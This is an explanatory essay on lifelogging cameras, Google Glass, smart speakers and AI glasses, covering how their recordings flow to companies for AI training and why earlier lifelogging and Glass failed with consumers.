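# Lifelogging, Google Glass, smart speakers and body cameras: what they suggest about AI access to personal data

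## What counts as continuous capture, and why do AI companies want it?

Lifelogging means automatically recording one's own life and keeping the record for later use. A lifelogger might wear a small camera that takes a picture every thirty seconds, then look through the pictures that evening to find out where they left an umbrella. Engineers have built devices of this kind for about fifty years. They have also built smart speakers, which sit in a room until somebody speaks to them.

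Two of these four technologies were widely adopted. Consumer lifelogging cameras never found more than a small market, and OMG Life, which sold one called the Autographer, had gone out of business by late 2016. Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body* recounts that some bars and cinemas banned Google Glass, a small computer and camera on a spectacle frame. Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015. Smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with microphones and a voice assistant, went into tens of millions of homes. Police body cameras, which officers wear on the chest, became ordinary equipment in much of American policing. Any explanation of the hostility to Glass has to be consistent with the wide adoption of smart speakers.

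The question has returned because AI companies now want such devices. Scientific American reports that in 2025 Amazon bought Bee, which makes an AI wristband, and Meta bought Limitless, which makes a pendant. It also reports that OpenAI has confirmed plans for its own device.

### Who records, and who decides

An ambient device stays in the room or on the body and senses its surroundings without anyone picking it up. Examples include smart speakers and AI glasses, which are glasses with a microphone, usually a camera, and a built-in AI assistant.

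Capture is continuous when a device records all the time or starts by itself, without anyone deciding to make each recording. For example, some dashboard cameras run whenever the engine does. Capture is triggered when the user presses a button or speaks a command, as when taking a photo with a phone.

Recording that starts by itself counts as continuous capture, however short the clips, because the wearer does not choose the moments. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in the Looki L1, a small wearable camera on sale since August 2025. Its "Story Mode" films short clips when the camera detects a meaningful change in the wearer's surroundings or activity. Software then turns the clips into daily summaries and an archive that the wearer can search by asking questions in ordinary language. The paper contrasts this with older wearables on which people recorded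 by hand. The contrast holds for most camera glasses but less well for lifelogging cameras, some of which were taking pictures unprompted a decade earlier. The AI that interprets the pictures is newer.

Smart speakers use triggered capture, not continuous capture, although their microphones are always on. The speaker checks incoming sound for a wake word and starts recording and sending audio only when it detects one. This check uses on-device processing, meaning that the analysis happens on the speaker itself and the company receives nothing. Sometimes the speaker mistakes another sound for the wake word and records anyway, which is called a false activation. AI glasses have the same fault. Meta calls such recordings "false wakes" and, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, removes them within 90 days of detecting them.

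Some features are hard to classify as either continuous or triggered capture. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a set of answers for shop staff, explains that Meta's glasses do not listen continuously by default, but that the wearer can start a "live AI" session, during which the assistant follows along until the wearer pauses or ends it. This is triggered capture because the wearer starts it, but one command can begin a long recording, and somebody who walks in ten minutes later would have trouble telling it from continuous capture.

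A bystander is somebody whom another person's device records, and the wearer is the person who owns and wears the device. If a father films his daughter through his glasses in a park, he is the wearer, and the stranger on the next bench is a bystander. The father has had the chance to read the terms of service, but the stranger has agreed to nothing and may not know that a camera is there. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains why. People nearby can see a photographer raise a phone, but camera glasses need only a light touch or a spoken command. The small light that signals recording is hard to see in bright surroundings, and it means little to people who have never had it explained to them.

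### From the shop to the training set

Between a device on a shelf and a model trained on its recordings lie six steps, which together make up the capture chain:

1. Sold: somebody buys the device.
2. Used: the owner wears it, or leaves it switched on.
3. Recording: the device captures sound or pictures.
4. Sent to the company: the recording leaves the owner's own devices.
5. Kept: the company stores the recording.
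6. Used for training: the company trains a later model on it.

A recording can stop at any of these steps. Suppose a woman who owns Ray-Ban Meta glasses, the best-known AI glasses, goes out to dinner. If she leaves the glasses at home, the chain ends at the first step. If she wears them but doesn't use the camera, it ends at the second. If she photographs the menu, the picture goes to the gallery on her phone. Engadget reports that, according to Meta, it stays there unless she shares it. If she doesn't, the chain ends at the third step.

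If she has turned on an optional setting called cloud media, the picture goes to Meta's servers, which store it for 30 days. Meta told Engadget that it does not train its AI on these pictures either. In this case, the chain ends at the fifth step.

Finally, suppose she asks the assistant which dishes contain nuts. The glasses take another photo of the menu for the assistant to analyse. This one never appears in her gallery. The first photo never left her phone, but Meta stores this one, and contractors may review and label it to help train Meta's AI systems.

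Nearly all of this rests on Meta's own descriptions, which differ slightly. Sunglass Hut's answers for its staff also say that Meta does not use gallery photos to develop AI, but add that once the owner shares them with a cloud service, that service's policies apply. The assurance that Engadget received did not include this qualification. The digital-rights group EFF advises owners to turn cloud media off. Even then, Meta automatically collects what it calls essential data, such as battery condition and how often the owner uses the glasses. Owners can choose separately whether to share additional data, but that choice does not cover photos and videos.

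The steps multiply, so sales figures alone give a poor idea of how much data a company holds. Suppose a company sells 1,000 pairs of glasses and people wear half of them, recording ten minutes a day each, for a total of 5,000 minutes a day. If a tenth of that goes to the company, it receives 500 minutes. If it keeps half and trains on half of what it keeps, 125 minutes reach a model, or 2.5% of what the glasses recorded. Doubling sales would double that amount, but so would sending a fifth of the recordings instead of a tenth, which a company can bring about by adding a feature or changing a default setting.

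Law and company policy mostly affect the last steps, and they can change the result without anyone buying anything. According to Sunglass Hut, Meta began using people's interactions with its assistant in the EU to improve its AI on 27 May 2026. In *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, Soares (2026) reports that EU member states support further changes to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The proposals would explicitly recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI on personal data and remove people's unconditional right to object.

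### Access during use and use for training

When the assistant checks the menu for nuts, a model processes personal data to help the person it belongs to. This access during use does not change the model, and if the company then deleted the photo, nothing would remain of it. If the company instead uses the data for training, it keeps the data and uses it to adjust the parameters of a later model, the numbers that determine what the model produces. The effect then reaches everyone who uses that model, and deleting the photo afterwards does not remove its influence.

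One recording can serve both purposes. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Legal*, Meta primarily uses voice recordings to carry out the wearer's request, but also stores them by default to improve its products and train its speech technology, with the help of human reviewers. Owners in the United States can delete these recordings but, as Engadget found, can no longer opt out of having Meta store them. Owners in the EU can opt out.

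A company could store years of a customer's recordings for that customer's assistant without training on any of them, so storage alone does not show which kind of access the company has. The Looki archive is useful to its wearer only because the recordings persist, and an assistant needs a record of last month to remember it. An estimate of how much training data a company gets from its devices is therefore a poor guide to how much of people's lives its assistants can see, which could grow very large while the amount of training data stays small.

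### An assistant that knows its user's situation

Personal context is information about someone's life that an AI system can use to act for them, such as a nut allergy or plans to have dinner with a sister on Friday. A language model's training covers restaurants and allergies in general, but not this person's allergy or plans.

Meta has made the most explicit case for getting this information from wearable devices. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 that glasses would become people's main computers because "they can see what we see, hear what we hear". Meta's *Contextual AI & the Future of Human Connection* records talks in which two of the company's research leaders developed the idea at its Connect conference that year. Michael Abrash, chief scientist of the Reality Labs division, used the example of conversation focus, a feature that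 helps the wearer follow a conversation in a noisy place. The wearer had to turn on the version that Meta had just announced. Abrash hopes that the glasses will eventually recognise when the wearer is struggling to hear, turn the feature on automatically, and amplify a friend's voice when the friend joins in. Other examples were help with finding lost keys, notes that appear during a meeting when they become relevant, and calls that get through only if they matter.

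Richard Newcombe, a research vice president, argued that an assistant has to see and hear a person's situation because nobody could describe all of it. By Newcombe's figures, speech carries roughly 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. Newcombe's own inputs, 150 words a minute at seven to ten bits per word, put speech nearer 20 bits per second, but the difference hardly matters next to a billion.

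The argument is weaker than it seems, because most of those billion bits are of no use to an assistant, and a nut allergy takes one short sentence to state. The examples differ in whether the user knows in advance that something will matter. Somebody who wants a menu explained can ask when it arrives, so triggered capture is enough. But nobody decides to photograph the moment they lose their keys, so an assistant can say where the keys are only if a device was already recording. Reminders that depend on noticing something, and recall of past conversations, also need capture that runs without a decision each time. How much continuous capture the assistant business requires therefore depends on how much people value these features over those that work with triggered capture. Meta, which sells the glasses, has an interest in a high estimate.

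### Video for training robots

The other use is robot development, which has little to do with anybody's personal life. Robot developers want a lot of first-person video, which is filmed from the position of the person doing the activity.

Robots that learn by imitation do badly in rooms and with objects that were missing from their training. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which adding more places and objects kept improving results, while extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Collecting such varied data with robots takes a lot of time and labor. The DROID project needed 50 people and 12 months to gather 350 hours of robot data in 564 scenes. Amirian and colleagues instead asked people to wear a phone on their heads while doing their ordinary work, and collected 10,124 hours from 12,227 people in 15,548 kitchens, workshops and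 other settings. Half of the contributors recorded about 21 minutes or less.

For a robot learning to make coffee, such video shows how a hand grips a cup and moves it under the grinder without spilling. A robot's arm does not move like a person's, so developers typically train a model on the human video first and then on a smaller set of demonstrations by the robot itself. There is fairly good evidence that the first stage helps. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compared versions of one model trained on five amounts of first-person video, evenly spaced from 0 to 7,831 hours, with the same robot data and number of training steps. The robot's success rate rose with each increase and had not levelled off at the largest amount, though the real-world test was small, with four tasks and 20 trials of each. *EgoScale* (2026) also found consistent gains from more human video, in this case for robotic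 hands.

The largest comparison comes from the technical report on a system called Dyna-2, whose results *ZEGO* (2026) summarises. Increasing the amount of human video from a thousand hours to a million raised the average score on 14 manipulation tasks from 20% to 53%, or about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase. If that rate held, another 11 points would require a total of ten million hours.

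At least one company is aiming for that figure. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup that pays people to film themselves at work with a small wearable camera, told Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, that its network recorded more than a million hours in the platform's first month and that it aims to pass ten million by March 2027. It also says that three of the top five AI labs are customers, without naming them. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on men and women who earn money by recording their housework. Others have less choice about recording. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (NPR, 2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month at a textile factory in the Indian city of Karur. She had worn a camera three times on instruction, and learned that the footage was for training robots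 only when NPR's reporter told her.

None of this video comes from consumers' glasses, and it is not obvious that they would be a good source. A robot developer doesn't need to know who is folding the towel, whereas an assistant is of little use until it has information about its user. Amirian and colleagues also dropped recordings in which the hands were mostly out of the picture, and cut out children, other people's faces, and private text such as documents and screens. The same filters would remove much of the ordinary footage from a walk or a family dinner. Owners of AI glasses could offer a lot of variety, since millions of them live and cook in different homes, but robot developers can already buy variety from people who agree to film their own hands.

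## Why did lifelogging research not become an everyday habit?

By 2007 lifelogging had working cameras, cheap storage and Microsoft's backing, but it never became a habit. In 2016 Gordon Bell, the engineer who had done most to promote it, told reporters that he had stopped. Privacy concerns probably helped to end a military project. Elsewhere the problem was that recording took some effort every day, and the people who did it seldom found a reason to look at what they had stored.

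### Recording everything

Steve Mann, one of the first lifeloggers, wore a head-mounted camera at MIT in the 1990s and recorded his daily life on video tape. The writer Kevin Kelly recalls in The Technium's *Lifelogging, An Inevitability* that the camera half hid Mann's face and made it hard to be natural around him. By 2005 Mann was teaching at the University of Toronto and, according to Steven Cherry in IEEE Spectrum, had spent week after week seeing and recording the world through a video camera he designed. Mann kept going, but hardly anyone followed his example. Kelly also met Ted Nelson, who was recording all his conversations in the mid-1980s. As far as Kelly knows, nobody, including Nelson, has gone back to those recordings.

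Bell's project at Microsoft, MyLifeBits, was more thorough. In 1998 Bell decided to get rid of paper. A personal assistant spent several years digitising his articles, letters and photographs, and Bell even scanned the logos on mugs and T-shirts (Bell and Gemmell, 2007). From 2001 he and his colleagues built software to manage these files and collect more. The software kept a copy of every web page he visited and every instant message, recorded phone calls, logged keystrokes, and tracked his location with a GPS receiver.

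In November 2005, the archive described in *MyLifeBits* (Gemmell, Bell and Lueder, 2006) held 245,371 items and took up 107.6 gigabytes. Emails and web pages made up more than two thirds of the items but only about 6% of the storage. The 1,303 videos took up more than half of the storage.

All this went into a database instead of folders. Each item had about 20 attributes, such as its date, and could be linked to other items, for instance a photo to the person in it. This let Bell search by association. In an example from Gemmell and colleagues, a user remembers nothing about a document except having looked at it on a trip to Boston. The user picks a point on the Boston part of the GPS trail, lists everything the computer logged that day, and finds the document there.

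Bell's archive sometimes worked very well. He used it to give doctors the records of a heart bypass from 25 years earlier and to find a photograph of a dead friend for a newspaper obituary. But Kelly quotes the journalist Clive Thompson, who asked Bell over lunch to find a newspaper column that Bell had liked. The search returned scores of columns by the same writer, and Bell couldn't pick out the right one. While searching for a phone call, he complained, "I either get nothing or I get too much!"

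The developers admitted a more basic problem, which was that the collection was so large that its owner could not remember most of what was in it, and so would never search for it. Their best remedy was a screensaver that showed random photos and clips. Before they had the screensaver, they almost never watched their videos. In *MyLifeBits*, a later talk about the project, Bell still called it the best use for his photographs.

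The archive did have some use, though. When Gemmell's hard drive failed and he lost four months of saved web pages, he told Thompson that it was like having his memories stolen. He missed a record that had built up automatically while he worked and that he could search by typing.

### The SenseCam and a cancelled military project

Bell took pictures with a SenseCam, a pager-sized camera that Lyndsay Williams had invented at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England. It hung from the neck and had no buttons. *Passive Capture and Ensuing Issues for a Personal Lifetime Store*, by Gemmell, Williams and colleagues, describes what triggered it. A sensor measured the light every second, and the camera took a picture if the light had doubled or halved since the last reading, because the wearer had probably walked through a door. An infrared sensor, like those in burglar alarms, triggered a picture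 when a warm body was in front of the lens. Movement, a change in temperature or the passing of time could also trigger one.

At first, about half of the pictures triggered by movement were blurred. The engineers cut this to below 10% by making the camera wait until it was turning at less than 20 degrees a second. The camera could store about 2,000 small pictures and ran for 12 hours on two AA batteries.

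SenseCam was designed with uses such as finding lost keys in mind, an example that Meta's researchers were still using in 2025. In 2004 Gemmell and colleagues had only three full-time users and acknowledged that short tests could not show what a large personal archive was worth. Late in 2005, according to Cherry, 12 SenseCams existed. Microsoft planned to make 100 of a new version by hand, for researchers, and had no immediate plans to sell it. A small English company, Vicon, later manufactured the camera, mainly for people with impaired memory.

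The US military's version ended sooner. In 2003 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, invited proposals for LifeLog, a project to gather a person's communications, movements and activities into one searchable record. Civil-liberties groups objected that the government could use it to profile people, and Congress had just cut off money for another DARPA programme, Total Information Awareness, over similar fears. DARPA cancelled LifeLog early in 2004, citing a change in priorities. Nobody had yet built the system, so its cancellation is evidence about the politics of a government lifelog but not much evidence about whether people would have wanted one of their own.

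### What the pictures did for memory

The strongest evidence that a lifelog could help anybody came from Mrs B, a patient whose memory had been severely damaged by a brain infection. In 2004 Narinder Kapur and Emma Berry, neuropsychologists at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, gave her a SenseCam. According to *A Memorable Device*, she normally forgot events after three to five days, and rereading a diary helped her remember them for only about two weeks.

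Mrs B wore the camera during events, then loaded the pictures onto a computer and watched them in quick succession. For comparison, she reviewed other events in a written diary. She could recall about 80% of recent events with the pictures and about 49% with the diary. She still remembered the events 11 months afterwards, even though she had not looked at the pictures for three months. She remembered nothing from the diary a month after she stopped reading it.

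Two later studies support this. *The Neural Basis of Effective Memory Therapy* (Berry, Hampshire and colleagues) found that Mrs B remembered an event much better after four and a half weeks if she had viewed its pictures every two days. In *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life* (Browne, Berry and colleagues), a second patient reviewed pictures over two weeks and recalled significantly more detail than with a written diary, the control. *The Use of a Wearable Camera, SenseCam, as a Pictorial Diary* (Berry, Browne and colleagues, 2006) reported that its patient also felt less anxious and more relaxed in company.

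Each of these studies covers one patient, and the camera was only part of the treatment. Cherry describes what seems to be the same couple going through the day's pictures in the evening and stopping to talk over the important ones. Reviewing pictures repeatedly is a form of rehearsal, which would help strengthen a memory. People who already remember their days well enough have little reason to spend their evenings this way.

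*Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past* (Sellen, Fogg and colleagues, 2007) tested 19 healthy undergraduates, who wore a SenseCam for eight hours a day on two days. The camera took an average of 643 pictures a day automatically, and the researchers asked the students to take at least 40 more by pressing a button. Three and ten days later, the students had two minutes to write down everything they could recall about half of one day. They then looked at ten pictures, their own or another student's, and had two more minutes to add to the account. For each event, they marked whether they could relive it in their mind's eye ("remember") or had only worked out that it must have happened ("know"). Ten students repeated the test after four months.

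The students remembered more additional events after seeing their own pictures than after seeing someone else's. The automatic pictures prompted more of these memories than the ones the students had chosen to take, which surprised the researchers. This favours continuous capture, though the camera had no viewfinder, which may have made the deliberate pictures worse.

Remembering and knowing seemed to change differently over time. After four months, the students' own pictures still helped them work out what they had done as well as after three days. The pictures' ability to bring an event back to mind appeared to fade along with ordinary forgetting, but Sellen and colleagues presented this as a conjecture. The main analysis covered only ten people, and the test was flawed because wearing an odd device made the day itself more memorable, so the students recalled more about camera days even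 before they saw a picture.

### Why archives stayed closed

In 2010 Sellen and a colleague, Steve Whittaker, turned these doubts into a broader argument. Developers had set out to capture everything, they argued, without saying what the record was for. Sellen and Whittaker distinguished five uses:

- Recollecting: reliving an event in detail, for example to retrace one's steps and find a lost object.
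- Reminiscing: going back to the past for pleasure, alone or with family.
- Retrieving: finding a particular document, email or fact.
- Reflecting: looking for patterns in one's life, such as how mood varies with exercise.
- Remembering intentions: recalling at the right moment something one meant to do, such as taking a pill.

Each use of a lifelog calls for a different design. Reminiscing needs pictures that people can enjoy together, retrieving needs good search, and a reminder needs little stored content but must arrive at the right time and place. Most lifelogging systems were designed for recollecting and retrieving, though their designers usually didn't say so, even though people have more trouble remembering what they intend to do than what they have done.

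People often get little from the digital archives they already have. Those with thousands of digital photos never open most of them. When researchers asked people with large digital collections to pick the objects in their homes that held memories, fewer than 2% of their choices were digital. Recorded lectures did not significantly improve students' grades. Poor search could not explain all of this, because systems for recording meetings and lectures often had sophisticated search tools, and studies of personal computers had found no consistent evidence that people search more when search improves. People also tend to rely on their own memory when they feel sure of it, and will accept a less accurate answer if it comes quickly.

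Finally, Sellen and Whittaker argued that a recording is a cue to memory rather than a memory itself. A photograph of lunch with friends may help its owner remember the lunch, or may only lead them to conclude, "I must have been there." Sellen and Whittaker therefore advised designers to stop trying to replace memory, find out where it fails, and record selectively for those situations.

Sellen and Whittaker's case is persuasive about cameras but less so about records in general. Much of their evidence concerns photos and files that people had saved on purpose. A strong counterexample is a system tested at Hewlett-Packard in the early 1990s, which linked audio recordings of meetings to the user's notes and beat pen and paper in both laboratory and field tests. Sellen and Whittaker also claimed more than the SenseCam data support. They wrote that the pictures' power to prompt recollection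 had dropped rapidly after only three months, but the original study contained only a cautious guess about a test at four months.

### The consumer cameras

Companies tried selling automatic cameras to the public. The Narrative Clip, from a Swedish start-up, fastened to clothing and took up to 120 pictures an hour. The Autographer, from a sister company of Vicon, took up to 360. Ten hours with an Autographer could produce 3,600 pictures, which would take an hour to look through at one second each.

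Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues (2014) studied what living with such a camera is like in *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras*. They gave 36 students at Indiana University a phone to wear on a bright red lanyard for a week. The phone took a picture every five minutes and had a sticker so that bystanders would know this. Bystanders mostly reacted with curiosity. The students could pause the camera, delete the last 15 to 60 minutes of pictures, or remove pictures during an evening review.

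The students mostly controlled what was recorded by pausing the device. The average student paused it about twice a day, usually to go to the bathroom or because recording was forbidden where they were. About 5% of pauses were to protect someone nearby, and a similar share were because of nudity. Only seven students used the button that deleted the last few minutes. In the evening reviews, 16 students deleted nothing, and one student accounted for 214 of the 476 deletions. The students preferred to prevent a picture rather than find and delete it later, and many took the device off.

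They were surprisingly relaxed about the remaining pictures and were willing to share 92% of them with everyone, including the public. The most common reason for withholding a picture was that there was no good reason to share it (36%). Other reasons were an object in the picture, often a computer screen (31%), the place (23%) and the people shown (18%). Most said that wearing the camera had not changed what they did. Most of those who did change their behavior had avoided some places or activities because they did not want to record them or the people there.

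These figures probably understate how hard the camera would be to wear in everyday life, since the university had forbidden the students to wear it in many places, and bystanders may have been more patient with a research project. Even so, Hoyle and colleagues found that 64% of the students had been comfortable using the camera, but only 31% wanted to buy one. Embarrassment cannot fully explain that gap, and a week of wearing the camera had given most of the students no reason to own one.

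Computerworld's *Lifelogging is dying, right?* (2016) observed that the public was also rejecting lifelogging cameras. Narrative, which made one, announced in September 2016 that it was closing, and the maker of another, the Autographer, failed too. MIT Technology Review's *Life logging is dead long live life logging* (2016) reported that Chris Anderson, a former editor of Wired, had stopped tracking his activity, work and sleep after years because it had taught him nothing he couldn't have guessed.

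Bell had stopped too. He said in CIO's *Lifelogging is dead (for now)* (2016) that lifelogging "wasn't something that was bringing a lot of value to my life". He thought the attempt had come too early, because a mobile device could not yet record everything automatically and the resulting terabytes were hard to manage. He also thought the smartphone had taken over much of the job. Xconomy's *Microsoft’s Kin Phones Resurrect the Lifelogging Debate* (2010) had predicted that limited kinds of lifelogging would become common but few people would choose to record everything.

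In Business Insider's *This Microsoft legend has a mind-blowing theory*, from the same month, Bell was still searching emails that went back to the 1980s, and at 81 he wore three fitness watches to check that his pacemaker was working properly. The emails had accumulated without any effort to record them, and the heart data helped him answer a question that mattered to him, whereas the camera took effort to use and didn't help him answer any such question.

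### Does AI search change the answer?

Bell thought artificial intelligence might one day make a full lifelog practical. The 2016 CIO article went further, predicting that everyone would want lifelogging once it stopped creating work for them, and that people would ask an assistant for the name of a restaurant they had enjoyed in London years earlier.

The search part of that forecast has largely come true, as the Looki camera's archive shows. Bell could not find the newspaper column because he had scores of matches and no way to describe the one he meant. A current language model can work from a vague description and read or summarise all the matches in seconds.

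Questions about days of continuous video are harder. For EgoLife, a 2025 research project, six people wore camera glasses while living together for a week, and researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about past events, habits and the use of objects. The leading models tested at the time answered less than 40% correctly. By January 2026, a system called EGAgent, which first maps the people, places and objects in the video and how they relate over time, had reached about 57%. Models have improved considerably since then, so the current figure is probably higher. Reliability still matters more here than in most searches, because the wearer has usually forgotten the right answer. Checking it means going back through the video, which the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary.

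Of Sellen and Whittaker's five uses, AI helps most with retrieving, where the owner wants a fact and does not care whether the memory comes back. The SenseCam study suggests that pictures remain useful for this for months. AI could help as much with remembering intentions, since an assistant that follows what its user is doing can give a reminder at the right moment, which an archive of photographs cannot do. For reflecting, a model can look for patterns that nobody would have the patience to find, though Anderson complained that the patterns were dull. AI changes reminiscing least, because a family that enjoys old photographs wants to look at them, and a correct answer about who was at the party is a poor substitute.

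The objection that people never look back at their recordings is now much weaker, because a model can search the recordings for them. Two problems remain. People consult a record only when they doubt their own memory, so somebody who is confidently wrong about what the plumber promised will not ask. An assistant could correct them without being asked, but it would have to listen to their conversations and interrupt them. Recording also takes effort. People still have to charge the camera, remember to wear it, and take it off at the bathroom door, as Hoyle's students did. Better search would have to make the archive valuable enough to justify that effort.

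Benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions that researchers have written, so they cannot settle the long-standing doubt about lifelogging, which is whether owners would have any questions to ask. The best evidence would be how often people who have worn a lifelogging camera for a year ask about something more than a few weeks old. Studies of desktop search give reason not to assume that they would ask often.

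## Why did Google Glass fail with consumers?

Google Glass probably failed with consumers mainly because many owners could not find much to do with it, a problem that would have remained even if it had offended nobody. It was also expensive and odd to look at, and its battery life was poor. The best-known explanation is that people did not want strangers to film them. There is good evidence that some people objected, but little evidence that their objections kept buyers away.

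### From prototype to withdrawal

Google announced Glass in April 2012. Besides the camera, the frame had a small display near one eye, a microphone and a touchpad. In June, skydivers wearing Glass landed on the roof of the San Francisco hall where Google was holding its developer conference, and the company took orders from developers there at $1,500 each. Early in 2013 it chose another 8,000 buyers, whom it called Explorers, through a social media contest. Deliveries began that April.

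Anyone in the United States could buy Glass for one day in April 2014, when a limited stock sold out, and again from May. British buyers could get it from June for £1,000. On 15 January 2015 Google announced that it was ending the Explorer programme, and CBS News' *Google ends its Google Glass Explorers program* gave 19 January as the last day of sales. Google released a workplace version in 2017 and a second one in 2019, then stopped selling Glass to workplaces on 15 March 2023.

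Consumers could therefore buy only a prototype, and some people dispute that Glass failed. Google's January 2015 announcement, quoted in eWeek's *Google Ending Its Google Glass Explorer Edition*, described the Explorer programme as "a kind of 'open beta'", meaning a public test. In *Google explains why and how Glass failed*, Hatmaker thought that Explorers who had known what they were signing up for might not see a failure. The Conversation replied, persuasively, that if Glass had sold well, everyone would soon have forgotten words such as "pilot".

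### What Glass could record

Glass used triggered capture, which the wearer started with a button on the frame or a spoken command. Google's *Tech specs* list five-megapixel photos, 720p video and a battery that lasted a day with typical use, but less with filming. According to Google's instructions, videos stopped after ten seconds unless the wearer extended them, and extended videos continued until the storage or battery ran out. A wearer could choose to film a whole conversation, but unlike the SenseCam, Glass could not keep a record of the whole day.

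EPIC's *Google Glass and Privacy*, a briefing by an American privacy campaign group, acknowledged that the first version could record only in segments, though EPIC expected that later versions might record all the time. Its main argument was that people nearby could not tell whether Glass was recording, so they had to behave as if it always might be. On this view, Glass could stop somebody from talking freely in a bar even when its camera was off.

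Google responded that people nearby could tell when the camera was in use because the display lit up. It forbade app developers to switch the display off while filming. But the display also lit up when the wearer was looking at something else, such as directions, so a lit display was a poor sign that the camera was in use. One developer had already written an app that took a picture when the wearer winked.

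### Letters from legislators and regulators

On 16 May 2013, when few people outside the technology industry had seen Glass, eight members of the US House of Representatives' privacy caucus wrote to Google's chief executive, Larry Page. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that they asked how Google would protect people who were not using Glass, and whether the device could identify strangers by their faces. They also brought up Google's recent agreement to pay $7 million to settle claims by 38 states that it had collected data from private Wi-Fi networks without permission. So part of their worry was about Google itself, and would have applied to almost any device it made with a camera.

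Within weeks Google announced that it would not approve facial recognition apps for Glass until it had strong privacy protections. The ban covered only apps that needed Google's approval. In July Stephen Balaban, co-founder of the software company Lambda Labs, avoided the ban by installing his own operating system on Glass. His software scanned a face and listed what the person had in common with the wearer, such as mutual friends.

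On 18 June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2013) announced that its head and 36 counterparts at other data protection authorities, including the chairman of the EU authorities' joint working party, had sent Page eight questions. They complained that most of what they knew about Glass came from the press and Google's own publicity. Google (2013) replied nine days later, describing the button, the spoken commands and the lit display, and repeating the decision on facial recognition. It did not explain what information it would collect through Glass or how it would use it, and did not take up the authorities' request to try the device.

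The letters added to the bad publicity, but neither ordered Google to do anything, and the company opened sales to the American public the following spring.

### Why bars, casinos and cinemas banned it

The first ban on Google Glass came in March 2013, before any of the contest winners had received their glasses. Dave Meinert, who owned the 5 Point, a dive bar in Seattle, told a radio station that his customers did not want anyone to film them secretly and post the footage online. He also admitted that "part of this is a joke", meant to get a reaction on Facebook (Washington Times, 2013). Another of Meinert's businesses, the Lost Lake Cafe, later threw out a customer who refused to take off his Glass. The owners said staff could not easily tell whether Glass was in use (ABA Journal, *Restaurant ejects diner who insisted on wearing Google Glass*). One partner said that, by contrast, everyone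 can see when someone takes out a camera.

In June 2013, New Jersey's gaming regulator told Atlantic City's 12 casinos to bar gamblers from wearing Glass. According to CBS News' *New Jersey Casinos Ban Google Glass*, the reason was that gamblers could use it to cheat at cards. Salon's *Casinos ban gamblers from using Google Glass* (2013) notes that anyone who wanted to take pictures on a New Jersey casino floor already had to give five days' notice and get the regulator's approval.

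Cinemas were worried about piracy. In October 2014 the cinema owners' association and the MPAA, which represented the big film studios, added wearable devices to their rule that audiences must turn off and put away recording equipment (MPAA, 2014).

Casinos and cinemas would have banned Glass even if no customer had minded it, so lists of places that banned it are weak evidence that the public feared being filmed. The bans in bars do support the privacy explanation, although the two Seattle refusals came from the same owner, who was partly after publicity. An incident in February 2014 also supports it. A woman wearing Glass said that people in a San Francisco bar had attacked her, and witnesses suggested that they were upset that she might be recording.

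### What café customers objected to

In *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno interviewed 31 people who had just been sitting near someone wearing video glasses with a non-working camera attached, rather than Glass itself. One researcher wore the glasses into a café, ordered something and sat down to work. The other, who had come in earlier, watched the customers and then approached some of them for an interview. The pair did this 12 times in eight Seattle cafés during the spring and summer of 2013.

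Sixteen of the 31 customers were indifferent to being near the glasses, 12 reacted negatively and one reacted positively. Eleven had not particularly noticed the glasses, even though the researchers had looked for customers who seemed to react. When asked, ten thought recording with the glasses was much the same as recording with a phone, and eight thought it was different.

More than half of the participants mentioned how subtle the glasses were. A dance student said that filming with a phone is obvious, but that with glasses she would wonder whether the wearer was recording her conversation. She asked, "Does it blink?" Eight people thought bystanders would not expect glasses to record because so few glasses did, and at least one of them expected this to change if recording glasses became popular. The lifelogging study at Indiana University also suggests that subtlety mattered, since a sticker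 there disclosed the camera and bystanders were mostly curious.

Other objections depended on the circumstances. People named bathrooms, bedrooms and other people's homes as places where nobody should record. They also cared about what they were doing at the time and where the video might end up. A retired marine biologist said he wouldn't mind being recorded if the wearer didn't look like a pervert. Some feared that a viewer would identify somebody in the footage. A foster mother worried about the children in her care, and a social services worker worried about women whose violent former partners were looking for them.

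Seventeen of the 31 wanted wearers to ask permission before recording them, though some doubted that this was practical. Twelve were interested in a device that would block recording and six were not. The rest gave no clear answer or were not asked. One woman who was very keen on blocking wanted it mainly for the other cameras around her, because she trusted the average person wearing the glasses.

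Denning and colleagues treat their counts as rough, and their sample was small and came from one city full of technology companies. They left out customers who were absorbed in their laptops or in conversation, who might have minded more if the glasses had pointed at them. Still, the study does not show a widespread backlash. A large minority of people felt uneasy, mostly because they could not tell what the wearer was doing, and a considerate wearer could have met most of their conditions.

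### Google's own account

At the South by Southwest festival in March 2015, Astro Teller, who ran the Google X laboratory where Glass began, said Google's mistake was allowing and sometimes encouraging too much attention for what was only a test. He also named battery life and the need for new social norms as problems. CIO's *GoogleX exec* adds that Google's executives had repeatedly given dates for an official release, although the device was never close to ready.

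The publicity helps explain why a device with so few owners drew letters from 37 regulators. It is a much weaker explanation for poor demand, because publicity usually increases sales of products people want.

Teller accepted that worries about privacy were legitimate but thought the reaction to Glass was out of proportion. He told the audience that a bar already has video cameras all over it, and called Glass "a rounding error on the number of cameras in your life". He was right about the number of cameras, and five of the café customers made a similar comparison with security cameras. But a bar's cameras belong to the bar, whose owner has little reason to post footage of customers online. Meinert's customers feared being filmed by another customer, who might post the footage.

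The Register (2015) rejected Teller's account and blamed the wearers, some of whom had behaved badly in bars within months of the launch. People used the insult "Glassholes" for wearers who filmed others and for those who kept looking at the display and ignored whoever was in front of them.

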